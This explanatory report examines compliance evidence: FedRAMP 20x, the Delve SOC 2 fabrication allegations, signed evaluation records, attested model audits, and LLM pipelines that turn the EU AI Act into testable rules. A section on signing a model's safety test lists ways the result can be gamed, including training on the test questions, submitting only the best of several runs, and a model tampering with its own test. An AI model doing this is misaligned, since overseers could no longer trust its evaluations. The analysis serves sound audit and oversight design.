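Some vendors have misreported what is mandatory. GovDataHosting's *FedRAMP 20x and New Certification Classes* says that all new Rev5 submissions must be in OSCAL from 30 September 2026. That date comes from the proposal, which would also have accepted other formats. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

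### What auditors gained

The clearest gain is fresher evidence. FedRAMP's *Certification Package Overview* (2026) requires a Class C provider on the 20x route to update its package at least every two weeks, while Rev5 still allows a year. The 20x provider must also check its machines at least every three days instead of every month. Providers may not keep to these minimum frequencies, but auditors could find out from the dates in the records.

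Assessors can also cover more of each service under 20x. A Rev5 provider may spread the assessment of some controls over three years, while a 20x assessment covers every indicator every year. With automated tests, assessors can often check results from every server rather than a sample.

Comparing services is harder because each provider chooses what to measure, even though the files have the same basic fields. Suppose a rival of the Heron service counts a server as restricted if it has any firewall. The rival would show a perfect record all year, while Heron would show a failure on 29 November because its test was stricter. An agency that compared only the figures would wrongly pick the rival. Teuscher stresses that the aim is an accurate picture of risk, not a perfect score, but providers competing for customers have a reason to choose tests they will pass. Requiring every provider to run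 a few standard tests alongside its own would make the figures easier to compare.

FedRAMP says that practices such as consistent file formats and clear definitions of failure "significantly sped up review times" in the second pilot, but it gives no times. The first approvals came about three and a half months after the pilot opened, but that period includes more than the review, and FedRAMP gives no Rev5 figure to compare it with. FedRAMP's target for its own final review under Rev5 was already 30 days, so most of any saving would have to come earlier, when the provider prepares its evidence and the assessor checks it. Another listed practice was for the assessor to review the provider's test code, which may have saved FedRAMP time partly by giving the assessor more to do. To show a real saving, FedRAMP would have to publish the hours that providers, assessors and its own staff spent on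 each service.

### Are the services more secure?

Security could plausibly improve, because frequent tests shorten the time that a mistake like the open port goes unnoticed, and a company that has to test its settings may design a simpler system. Teuscher's team, for instance, changed how it ran a scanning tool so that it no longer had to maintain operating systems of its own. But neither his report nor FedRAMP's recap of the second pilot compares break-ins, serious weaknesses or repair times under the two methods.

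The new rules should produce some of the missing data. Providers must list their security incidents in quarterly reports, and many will move from Rev5 to 20x over the next two years, so researchers could compare the same services before and after the change. Comparing counts could mislead them, because a provider that looks for problems every three days will find more than one that looks every month, even if its service is safer. The time between a mistake and its repair would be a better measure than the number of mistakes.

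Assessors could also run drills, asking a provider to open a forbidden port on a harmless test server and timing how long the provider's records take to show it. In the Heron example, the open port should show up in less than a day if the server is in the inventory; otherwise the records will keep showing 40 out of 40.

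## Delve: allegations that compliance evidence was fabricated

Private companies that buy cloud software often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's security. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps suppliers get one. In March 2026 an anonymous former customer accused it of inventing evidence for its customers and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. Delve denies the accusations. If they are true, checking the reports for completeness would not have exposed the fabrication, because they had all the usual parts.

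### Three parties to one report

SOC reports date from 2011. For these reports, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a certified public accountant examines a company's controls over customer data and judges whether the controls are well designed and work. A Type II report covers how the controls worked over a period of months.

Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* distinguishes the company being examined, the vendor whose software helps it run its controls and collect evidence, and the auditor who issues the report. The company describes its own system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The vendor may help the company choose controls, but the tests, results and opinion must come from the auditor. A buyer has little reason to trust them if they come from the vendor the company paid to get it through the audit.

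### What the leaked reports contain

In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been open to anyone online. One recipient, deepdelver, later analysed the files with other customers and described the results in *Delve*. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports they counted, 493 contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices, and 492 contained another sentence with the same grammatical mistake. Corporate Compliance Insights describes the 493 reports as "nearly identical", but that figure only counts reports that contain the sentence about security software.

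According to deepdelver, the auditor's sections of all 259 Type II reports had the same tests and results, including a sentence with the same missing word. In every report, the auditor supposedly could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. Shared wording in these sections is stronger evidence of fabrication than shared wording in the sections the company writes, because vendors commonly supply standard text for the latter.

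Suppose that each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for the whole period, which is generous. If the companies were independent of one another, the chance that all 259 did so is

$$0.95^{259} \approx 0.0000017$$

or less than two in a million. Somebody almost certainly copied the sentence without checking each company. The calculation can't show who copied it, or what the auditors did before they signed.

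Some of the draft reports already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion before the customers had supplied a company description, a network diagram or a signature. A company called "g", apparently a trial entry, also had an auditor's report. When deepdelver compared drafts with the final reports, the only difference in the example shown was the auditor's digital signature.

The accusations about the evidence itself rest more on customers' accounts. Most of Delve's "integrations", which were supposed to be live connections to a company's other software, allegedly only asked for screenshots. A live connection could read the settings of every laptop each day, whereas a screenshot captures one screen at one moment and anyone can edit it. Delve also allegedly offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and marked checks as passed for employees who hadn't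 done them.

### Delve's reply, and what nobody disputes

Delve first replied publicly on 20 March. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company argued that most compliance software lets customers adopt a fixed set of controls, so some overlap between reports is normal. It said its templates were "starting points only" and that customers were responsible for reviewing and changing them.

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later responded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, calling the posts a mix of fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots and data taken out of context. Kaushik believed that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen the spreadsheet, and complained that the posts ignored more than 600 automated tests. But Kaushik admitted that Delve had fallen short of its own standard as it grew. The company offered free re-audits,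 removed some audit firms from its network and halted any automation involving audit work.

Both sides therefore agree that the spreadsheet was Delve's, and that Delve supplied templates for policies, board meetings and risk assessments. The alleged theft doesn't settle whether the contents were accurate. The template explanation is reasonable for a list of controls but weaker for test results, because an auditor can't know that a control works before seeing evidence. Delve could say the results were placeholders that an auditor would change after finding a problem. The auditors' working papers would be the best evidence on this point, since they should show what the auditors tested and when.

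A class action in a federal court in Texas also names Delve. According to ComplianceHub, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a software library whose maker had obtained its security certifications through Delve, and people then stole data from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated the certifications. They would also have to connect the certifications to the theft, which began with stolen publishing credentials. No court had found any defendant liable when ComplianceHub described the case. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory, which is not a finding of fraud.

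The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2, responded to the wider problem in May 2026 without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that audits fail professional standards if the auditor produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests instead of adapting them to each company's risks. If the final Delve reports matched the drafts, they would probably fail these standards even if every result in them were true.

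### What a hash and a signature establish

Software can't recognise invented board minutes by reading them, but it can make some kinds of forgery much harder. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. These are the first 16 characters that the common function SHA-256 gives for two words:

```text
hello  ->  2cf24dba5fb0a30e
Hello  ->  185f8db32271fe25
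```

Changing one letter of a file changes the whole hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same full hash. If an auditor receives a hash on Monday and the file on Friday, a match shows that the company had the same file on Monday, but not who wrote it or whether its contents were true.

A digital signature shows that someone with a secret key signed this exact file. A program makes the signature from the secret key and the file's hash, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. But the signature is still valid if someone stole the key, or if the signer never read the file, as with QinetiQ's representatives in the Nimrod case.

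A signed build or test record connects a result to what produced it. When a build server turns source code into a finished program, it can record the hash of the code, the instructions it followed and the hash of the program, and then sign the record. Anyone who receives the program can check that it came from that code. The server has to keep its signing key out of the programmers' reach, or they could sign any record they liked. A test machine can sign a record of an evaluation in the same way.

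### One result on its way to the auditor

Suppose that the company behind Heron tests version 2.1 on 1,000 dangerous requests, and that its policy allows at most 20 unsafe answers. The test machine signs a record like this one, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "model": "sha256:41c7...",
  "questions": "sha256:9e02...",
  "grading_program": "sha256:d85b...",
  "finished": "2026-11-20T14:05:00Z",
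  "answers": 1000,
  "unsafe_answers": 12
}
```

The auditor verifies the signature, compares the hashes with those of the released model and the approved test, and checks that 12 is no more than 20. A false or misleading result could still get through at every stage.

| Stage | What the checks would catch | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The company loads the model | A different version from the one it releases | A model that the company trained on the test questions |
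| The machine asks the questions | An easier set than the auditor approved | A poor set that the auditor did approve |
| A program grades the answers | A change to the grading program | A program that overlooks unsafe answers in Welsh |
| The machine signs the record | A record from someone without the key | A made-up result from an administrator who controls the machine |
| The company sends the record | Any change on the way | The best of several runs |

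The last row involves no forgery. A model's answers can vary between runs. Suppose Heron passes one run in five. If the company runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The company can then send the auditor only a passing run, which is genuine and correctly signed. Numbering every run would reveal the missing ones, unless the company has a second machine. A model that tampers with its own test could also get a validly signed result.

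Such records would have helped in the Delve dispute. If an independent service had time-stamped every piece of evidence and every opinion, a simple rule could have rejected any opinion that had no evidence or was older than its evidence. But the rule would still accept minutes of a board meeting that never took place if someone uploaded them before the auditor wrote the opinion.

### Testing a model that the auditor can't see

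The administrator in the fourth row is a problem because the company runs the test itself. The company may not want to give an auditor Heron's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the auditor may not want to give the company the questions. Researchers have proposed two ways to address this.

One approach is secure hardware, a processor with a sealed area that the machine's owner normally can't read or change. The company and the auditor first agree on a test program. The processor hashes the program inside the sealed area and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Once both sides have checked the signature, the company sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions. Only the score comes out. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran typical benchmarks on Meta's Llama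 3.1.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that the secure mode of these AI chips slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Physical access is a bigger worry. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues attached equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD secure processors, which let them forge the signatures. A company that tests Heron in its own data centre has this kind of access, so the machine would be safer in a building that neither side controls.

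The other proposal, a zero-knowledge proof, relies on mathematics instead of a sealed chip. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, which, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model on each question and calculates a proof that the committed weights produced its answer. The auditor can check the proof but learns nothing else about the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) combines such proofs into checkable statements about a model's accuracy or fairness.

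These proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 proofs would take more than ten days one after another, and the leading models are much larger. Newer methods and hardware will have reduced the time. The company also has to see the questions to run the model in this scheme, so it could train Heron on them first and commit to the weights afterwards.

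### Who chooses the auditor

Neither technique gives an auditor an incentive to find problems. In the SOC 2 market, the auditor's client is the company being examined, and a software vendor may have introduced them. Some vendors sell a package that includes the audit and set the auditor's fee, which *SOC engagements* warns may impair the auditor's independence. An auditor who gets most clients from one vendor, or has to meet the vendor's deadlines, has a similar conflict of interest. According to deepdelver, Delve cut its SOC 2 price from $15,000 to $6,000, added a second certification and a penetration test, and assured the customer that it had never failed an audit.

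Delve says its customers can choose their auditors, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). That would reduce Delve's influence over the audit, but the customer also wants to pass. Many buyers don't push for a stricter audit either. For example, quite a few large customers of deepdelver's company never looked at its report. IANS advises Delve's customers to get written confirmation that the auditors designed and carried out their own tests, which at least makes a false answer riskier.

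A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make audits more accurate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories that hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

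Repeating a measurement can expose false records that pass a provenance check. Suppose that a company has signed records of encryption on 100 laptops, all of which pass the check, but 20 of the laptops aren't encrypted. An auditor who inspects ten laptops at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one without encryption. The auditor must choose the laptops, since the company could offer ten encrypted ones. For Heron, the auditor could draw new questions after the company has fixed the model's hash, which would also prevent the company from training the model on them.

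Sampling across customers can reveal copying that is invisible in a single report. Accounting firms enrolled in the AICPA's peer review programme are reviewed every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). According to the May guidance, one SOC 2 file is often too few. If reviewers see signs of trouble, such as unreasonably short timelines, they may compare about five audits led by different partners. Five of the leaked Type II reports would have been enough to expose the repeated results. But a language model could easily write different board minutes for every company, and reviewers would then have to ask a few directors whether the meetings took place.

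## Turning the EU AI Act and other AI policies into rules with language models

An auditor can repeat a measurement only after somebody has decided what to measure, and AI law often leaves that decision open. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires some systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Researchers have begun to use language models to turn the Act and similar policies into rules that software can check, and their results give a first estimate of how much of each text could be tested by software.

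### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement. Others are part of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the articles as amended in July 2026.

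| Article | Main requirement | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Meet the other requirements, given the system's purpose and the state of the art | What the state of the art is |
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and test it against thresholds set in advance | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for biases | How representative is sufficient |
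| 11 | Write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date | Whether it demonstrates compliance |
| 12 | Record events automatically | Which events are relevant |
| 13 | Give users of the system clear and correct instructions, including its accuracy | Whether they can understand them |
| 14 | Let people oversee, override and stop the system | Whether they can do so effectively |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | What level is appropriate |

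A few provisions are precise enough to code almost directly. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Software could count the names in the log, but that wouldn't establish that both people had the necessary competence and training or that they looked at the photograph.

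### Later dates and late standards

These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates, but some sources still give the original date for Annex III. The Commission's earlier proposal also causes confusion, because it made the new dates depend on when technical standards were ready. The Council and the Parliament rejected that idea and chose fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

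Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Software can compare the dates, but a person has to decide whether further training, like that of the invented model Heron, is a significant change.

The late standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, so standards could settle some of the questions in the table's last column. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, originally had until April 2025 to adopt the standards, but the deadline moved to August 2026, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU.

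CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these standards in July. The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, which is outside Articles 8 to 15. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force since 14 October. The draft cybersecurity standard went out for comment in May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the publication date.

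To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on a draft that gets a positive response at the comment stage. They will address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Code based on the first version will therefore probably need revision soon.

### One clause on its way through the pipeline

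Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, present Policy to Tests, a pipeline that uses language models and conventional programs to extract rules from policy documents. One of their examples comes from Article 10(5), which let providers use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity or religion, to look for bias in a high-risk system. Among its conditions were these two:

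- Point (a): other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
- Point (f): the provider's records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not work.

The pipeline first splits a document into paragraphs. Datla and colleagues also tried splitting it into single sentences or overlapping groups of sentences. Single sentences lost qualifications stated in neighbouring sentences, and overlapping groups produced the same rule several times. An optional filter keeps the passages that seem to contain an obligation, for example because they set a deadline.

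A language model then turns each passage into one or more rules with fixed fields. For point (f), a simplified rule could look like this, with illustrative values:

```json
{
  "source": {"doc": "EU AI Act", "citation": "Article 10(5)(f)"},
  "scope": {"actor": ["provider"], "data_domain": ["sensitive data"]},
  "hazard": "needless use of sensitive data",
  "requirement": "Explain in the records why only sensitive data would do",
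  "is_testable": true,
  "testability": {"evidence_signals": ["attest_check"]}
}
```

The requirement is still an English sentence, as in FedRAMP's rules file, so a programmer or another model has to write the test. A language model acting as a judge looks for faults in the rule, such as an empty scope or an exception that conflicts with the requirement, and another model makes the smallest edit that fixes them.

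Next, a constraint solver can look for contradictions. Point (e) of the same paragraph required the provider to delete the sensitive data once it had corrected the bias. Suppose that a company's own policy is to keep all training data for five years:

```text
Article 10(5)(e):  bias corrected           →  data deleted
Company policy:    data under 5 years old   →  not (data deleted)
```

If the company corrects the bias after a year, it can't satisfy both rules, and the solver reports a conflict. But if the second rule ended in "data kept", the solver would report no conflict unless someone had also encoded that kept data isn't deleted.

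The pipeline also merges rules that mean nearly the same thing, and in this example it wrongly merges two. The language model had turned point (a) into a duty to "verify and document" that other data would not suffice. Point (a) doesn't mention documents, but the addition made it resemble point (f), so the pipeline merged them. Datla and colleagues present this as a success because they think both points express one obligation. But a provider could write in its records that synthetic data would not work without ever having tried it. If synthetic data would have worked, the provider would meet point (f) but break point (a), and a merged rule that only checks for the explanation would miss the violation.

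In the last main step, a language model decides whether each rule has an objective pass-or-fail test and what evidence the test would need, such as logs, settings, or the system's inputs and outputs. The model can also write sample prompts for rules that can be tested from inputs and outputs.

The example is now out of date. The Digital Omnibus deleted Article 10(5), according to the European Commission's *Article 10*. It moved the conditions to a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and providers of other AI. Datla and colleagues note that anyone can rerun the pipeline when a document changes. Rerunning it on Articles 8 to 15 would remove the old rule but miss the new one, because Article 4a is outside that range.

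### A third of the Act's rules

Datla and colleagues ran the pipeline on Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act and three other documents: NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, Microsoft's internal AI standard, and the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, a US law on health data. To provide a reference for scoring the pipeline, people also marked the passages that contained rules and extracted those rules by hand.

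| Document | Unique rules | Tagged testable | Testable from inputs and outputs | Share of human-marked passages found | Similarity to human-written fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| NIST framework | 117 | 43.6% | 7 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

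The paper reports 427 unique rules, of which the pipeline tagged 58.8% as testable. That total includes 42 rules from a fifth source, which the paper doesn't name. The other 385 rules come from the four documents in the table, and about 62% of them were tagged testable.

The gap between the AI Act and HIPAA is plausible, because HIPAA forbids specific acts, such as using genetic information to decide on insurance, while much of the AI Act requires something "appropriate" or "sufficient". But a language model assigned the tags, and the paper's column for how well they match people's labels repeats the share of passages found in every row, so it isn't a separate measure of the tags' accuracy.

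The zero for inputs and outputs would mean that an outside tester who can only query a system can't check any of the extracted rules. This seems too pessimistic for the Act as a whole. Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, and Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct. An outsider with suitable test cases could measure the accuracy and compare it with the declared figure. The pipeline might miss this test because it extracts rules passage by passage, and the test depends on reading the two articles together.

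### How close is the match with human work?

For the AI Act, Datla and colleagues' pipeline found 11 of the 20 passages in which people had identified rules, and the content of the fields scored only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results, from their own table, don't support the claim in their abstract that the generated rules closely match strong human baselines. Missed passages may lower the field score, but it is no higher than 0.30 for any of the documents.

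The strongest figure in favour of a close match is the F1 score, which combines the share of real passages found with the share of reported passages that are real. The paper gives 0.79 for the AI Act. With 11 passages found, 9 missed and no false alarms at all, the score would be

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 11}{2 \times 11 + 9} \approx 0.71$$

so 0.79 is impossible under the paper's definitions, and at least one of the figures must be wrong.

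The human reference contains exactly as many rules for each document as the pipeline produced, which would be very unlikely if people had extracted them independently. The annotators agreed well on which passages contain rules (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on whom a rule binds (0.63). Annotators normally disagree somewhat, as the Australian experiment with three coders showed, so no pipeline could match all of them.

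A better model helps. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini found about 93% of the passages before any repairs, with a field similarity of 0.36. The comparison probably used Microsoft's standard, because the percentages fit a document with 71 marked passages and only that one has 71, so the result may not carry over to the AI Act. Judging and repairing raised GPT-5-mini's scores slightly, and merging duplicates then lowered them again. Both models compared are now old, and current models would probably miss fewer passages.

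The pipeline processed the AI Act's articles in roughly an hour for about $3.50. Datla and colleagues estimate that experienced people would need four to seven hours to write the same 51 rules. That saving is trivial for a law that applies across the EU, because a regulator could pay ten lawyers to do the work and compare their versions. It matters more to a company that has hundreds of internal policies changing every few months and might otherwise never turn them into code.

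### Three rules and 60 prompts

Datla and colleagues tested whether such rules change what an AI system does by putting three rules from HIPAA into a filter on an assistant's answers. The rules limited the use of patients' data to permitted purposes, banned the use of genetic data in insurance decisions, and required the assistant to disclose payments for marketing. The researchers gave the assistant 60 prompts with and without the filter, and a language model judged whether each answer broke a rule.

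| Type of prompt | Violations without the filter | Violations with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmless prompts | 2% | 0% |
| 20 disguised prompts | 58% | 8% |
| 20 "compositional" prompts, which combine several elements | 42% | 6% |
| All 60 | 34% | 5% |

A fall from about 20 violations to three is too large to be chance. (The 2% can't come from counting 20 answers once, since a single violation would be 5%, so the researchers may have averaged several runs.) The trial supports the modest conclusion that a filter built from these three rules stopped most of the answers the judge considered violations.

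The trial doesn't show that the rules were right. The judge worked from a description of the same rules, so a mistranslation of HIPAA would have affected both the filter and the score. The same problem arises when a tester takes the expected answers for Robodebt from its business rules. The trial also counted only violations. A filter that blocked every answer would have scored 0% violations, so the researchers should also have counted the useful answers that the filter blocked. They compared the filtered assistant with one that had no filter. Comparing it with a handwritten filter, or with an assistant that had the text of HIPAA in its instructions, would have shown whether the pipeline adds anything.

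All three rules came from the document with the highest share of testable rules. The pipeline had found no rules in the AI Act that could be tested from inputs and outputs, so the same trial was not possible there.

### Obligations that people approve first

*Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026) leaves the interpretation to people. A compliance engineer writes each obligation as a short structured record specifying what to check, any threshold and how serious a violation is. Once people have approved the record, a conventional program turns it into a test, and the same record always produces the same test. The tests run on data that the AI system must supply about each of its decisions, including which model made it.

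They tried this on an AI scheduler that divides time on a supercomputer between research groups. One test, for fairness between two groups, amounts to this:

```python
disparity = abs(hours_a - hours_b) / max(hours_a, hours_b)
violation = disparity > threshold
```

If one group gets 100 hours and the other 70, the disparity is 0.3, which violates a threshold of 0.2. If one group's hours were missing from the data, this test would report no violation, like the Open Policy Agent rule with the deleted port. Sharma and Kunkel therefore have other tests that require the figures to be present.

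The published test reads its threshold from the decision data, which the scheduler supplies. A scheduler that declared a threshold of 1 would therefore always pass, even if one group got nothing. The test also ignores group size, so it would accept equal hours for a group of 5 researchers and a group of 50. Sharma and Kunkel call this measure of fairness illustrative and leave the choice of a better one to whoever governs the system.

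In 24 runs on invented decisions, the tests found the planted faults. A decision without an explanation failed the "EU" set of rules but passed the "US" and "China" sets, which didn't require one, so an organisation can switch between sets of rules without changing the scheduler. But each set has only a few rules, and passing the "EU" set falls far short of complying with the AI Act. The tests usually took between 15 and 60 milliseconds, fast enough to check every decision made by a scheduler like this one.

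The two methods would work well together. A language model could draft the records, people could correct them, and the conventional program could do the rest. For the clause on sensitive data, a reviewer could separate points (a) and (f) again before the mistake reached the tests. The reviewer would need to check the merged rule against the Act, though, because the rule looks sensible by itself.

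### Benchmarks in place of rules

In COMPL-AI (2024), Guldimann and colleagues interpret the AI Act in technical terms and test language models on a set of benchmarks. Datla and colleagues object that such suites use criteria fixed in advance rather than derived from the policy text. This is a fair description, but fixed benchmarks let everyone run the same test and compare scores.

A benchmark score is harder to relate to the Act because Articles 8 to 15 concern a system with a particular purpose, and a language model has many. A model that answers 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly might be good enough to sort job applications by language but far too inaccurate to reject applicants. The Act also sets no pass mark, so somebody has to choose one for each use. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness,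 which could eventually give benchmark suites more official weight.

### Seven gaps between the Act and generative AI

Even a perfect translation of Articles 8 to 15 into rules might fit generative AI badly. Paul and Nandy (2026) argue in *Governance-as-Code*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that the EU drafted these articles for systems that make predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. They identify seven gaps in how the articles apply to generative AI.

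| Article | The problem with generative AI |
|---|---|
| 9 | Updates can change a system without triggering a new assessment |
| 9 | New abilities emerge that nobody could predict from the system's parts |
| 10 | The same input can produce different outputs |
| 10 | Free text has no fixed categories for fairness measures to compare |
| 11 | Nobody can document every item in a huge set of training data |
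| 14 | AI agents act faster than people can supervise them |
| 15 | The range of possible outputs is unlimited, so testers can't cover it |

The gaps about fairness, supervision and unlimited outputs are the most convincing. An auditor can compare how often a lender approves men and women, but a page of financial advice has no approval rate to compare. A stop button, which Article 14 suggests, does little good if an agent has sent a thousand emails before anyone reads the first.

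Others are weaker. In their own slides, Paul and Nandy call it an error to demand that a company building on someone else's model document every training item. Such a company can rely on the model provider's summary and document only the data it controls. Article 10 covers the data used for training and testing, so it is not obvious why varying outputs would conflict with it.

Paul and Nandy give the example of an update to a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. After engineers rebuild the index, the share of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9%. The model hasn't changed, so no new assessment follows. Paul and Nandy conclude that the drop in quality would go undetected under Article 9, which they think is built around a single audit. But Article 9 requires a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life, and Article 15 requires consistent performance. The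 provider still has to notice and deal with the problem, though there may be no outside check that it has done so.

To close the gaps, Paul and Nandy wrote 43 criteria in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. Where the Act is vague, they choose a number and record where it came from. For example, a new version must reach this robustness score before release:

$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

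With a floor of 0.80, a baseline of 0.92 and a tolerance δ of 0.03, the new version must score at least 0.89. But if the baseline is always the previous version, the score could fall by 0.03 with every release until it reached the floor. A reviewer can spot this because the formula is written down, and Paul and Nandy hope that recording such choices will lead people to challenge them.

Paul and Nandy say their 43 criteria cover all of Articles 8 to 15, while Datla and colleagues found that only a third of the Act's rules are testable. These results seem to conflict because Datla and colleagues asked whether a rule extracted from the Act already has an objective test, whereas Paul and Nandy first decided what the vague words should mean. Almost any requirement becomes testable once somebody picks a number, so a high share of testable rules may only show that the coders made many decisions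 on the legislature's behalf.

Paul and Nandy applied the criteria to two company systems, an advisory chatbot and a content generator. The abstract of *Governance-as-Code* reports 12 failures that existing documentation tools had missed. According to the slides, a manual audit by experts had found the same 12, and the automated method took 18 hours of work instead of 72. Matching the experts in a quarter of the time is useful, especially for checks that must be repeated after every update. But a comparison with the audit can't reveal faults that the experts also missed, and neither the abstract nor the slides report the number of false alarms. Planting faults unknown to both the experts and the people who write the criteria would be a fairer test.

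## A credit-scoring model tested against coded EU AI Act controls

In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) wrote coded controls for a credit-scoring model, a use the AI Act classes as high-risk, and ran them on public data. Anyone can therefore redo the calculations, and doing so reveals several errors. Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, which makes the open-source software they used, and the paper declares this interest.

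### Sixteen new fields for OSCAL

OSCAL, the data format that NIST and FedRAMP developed for cloud security, has files for controls, test results and repairs, but no standard fields for something like a fairness measure. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add 16 properties to it. A simplified version of their sample control looks like this:

```yaml
control-id: credit-data-bias
metric_key: disparate_impact
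operator: ">="
threshold: 0.8
threshold_justification: EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)
risk_acceptance_criteria: at least 0.80 after mitigation
lifecycle_phase: training
enforcement_mode: block
risk_id: R-042
treatment_id: T-017
```

Disparate impact is the lower of two groups' rates of some outcome divided by the higher. If 60% of one group and 80% of another get a loan, the ratio is 0.75. The control requires at least 0.8 and cites the Four-Fifths Rule, a guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. "Block" means a failure stops the training run. The last two lines link the control to an entry in the company's list of risks and to the planned remedy, so an auditor who sees a failed ratio can find out why the company was measuring it.

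The most useful additions are probably the fields that record reasons. Besides the justification and the acceptance criterion, a control can point to a record of whom the company consulted about the threshold. Without these fields, an auditor who finds only "0.8" in a policy has to guess where the number came from.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues chose OSCAL partly because they believed FedRAMP requires it for all cloud services, but FedRAMP has never required providers to use it. Their other reasons are sounder: software for checking OSCAL files already exists, and one file can refer to controls from several laws and standards.

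### From a policy file to a repair list

The age check shows how a run works:

1. A compliance officer writes a control that disparate impact by age must be greater than 0.50.
2. A developer tells the software which column of the data contains age.
3. The software finds the function named in the control, calculates 0.286 and compares it with 0.50.
4. It records the value as an "observation" and the verdict, "not satisfied", as a "finding".
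5. Because the check failed, it also records a risk and opens an item in the plan of action, OSCAL's list of repairs.

Other parts of the software record the versions of the installed programs, the functions the training code calls and hashes of the data. The developer doesn't have to write a separate report, and the evidence is as recent as the last run.

The test used the German Credit dataset, which covers 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975. According to R Documentation's *german*, 700 were good credits and 300 were bad, and the sample heavily over-represents bad credits. The run produced five results.

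| Tested | Control | Result | Required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Size of the smaller class relative to the larger | 0.429 | > 0.20 | Pass |
| Data | Disparate impact by gender | 0.818 | > 0.80 | Pass |
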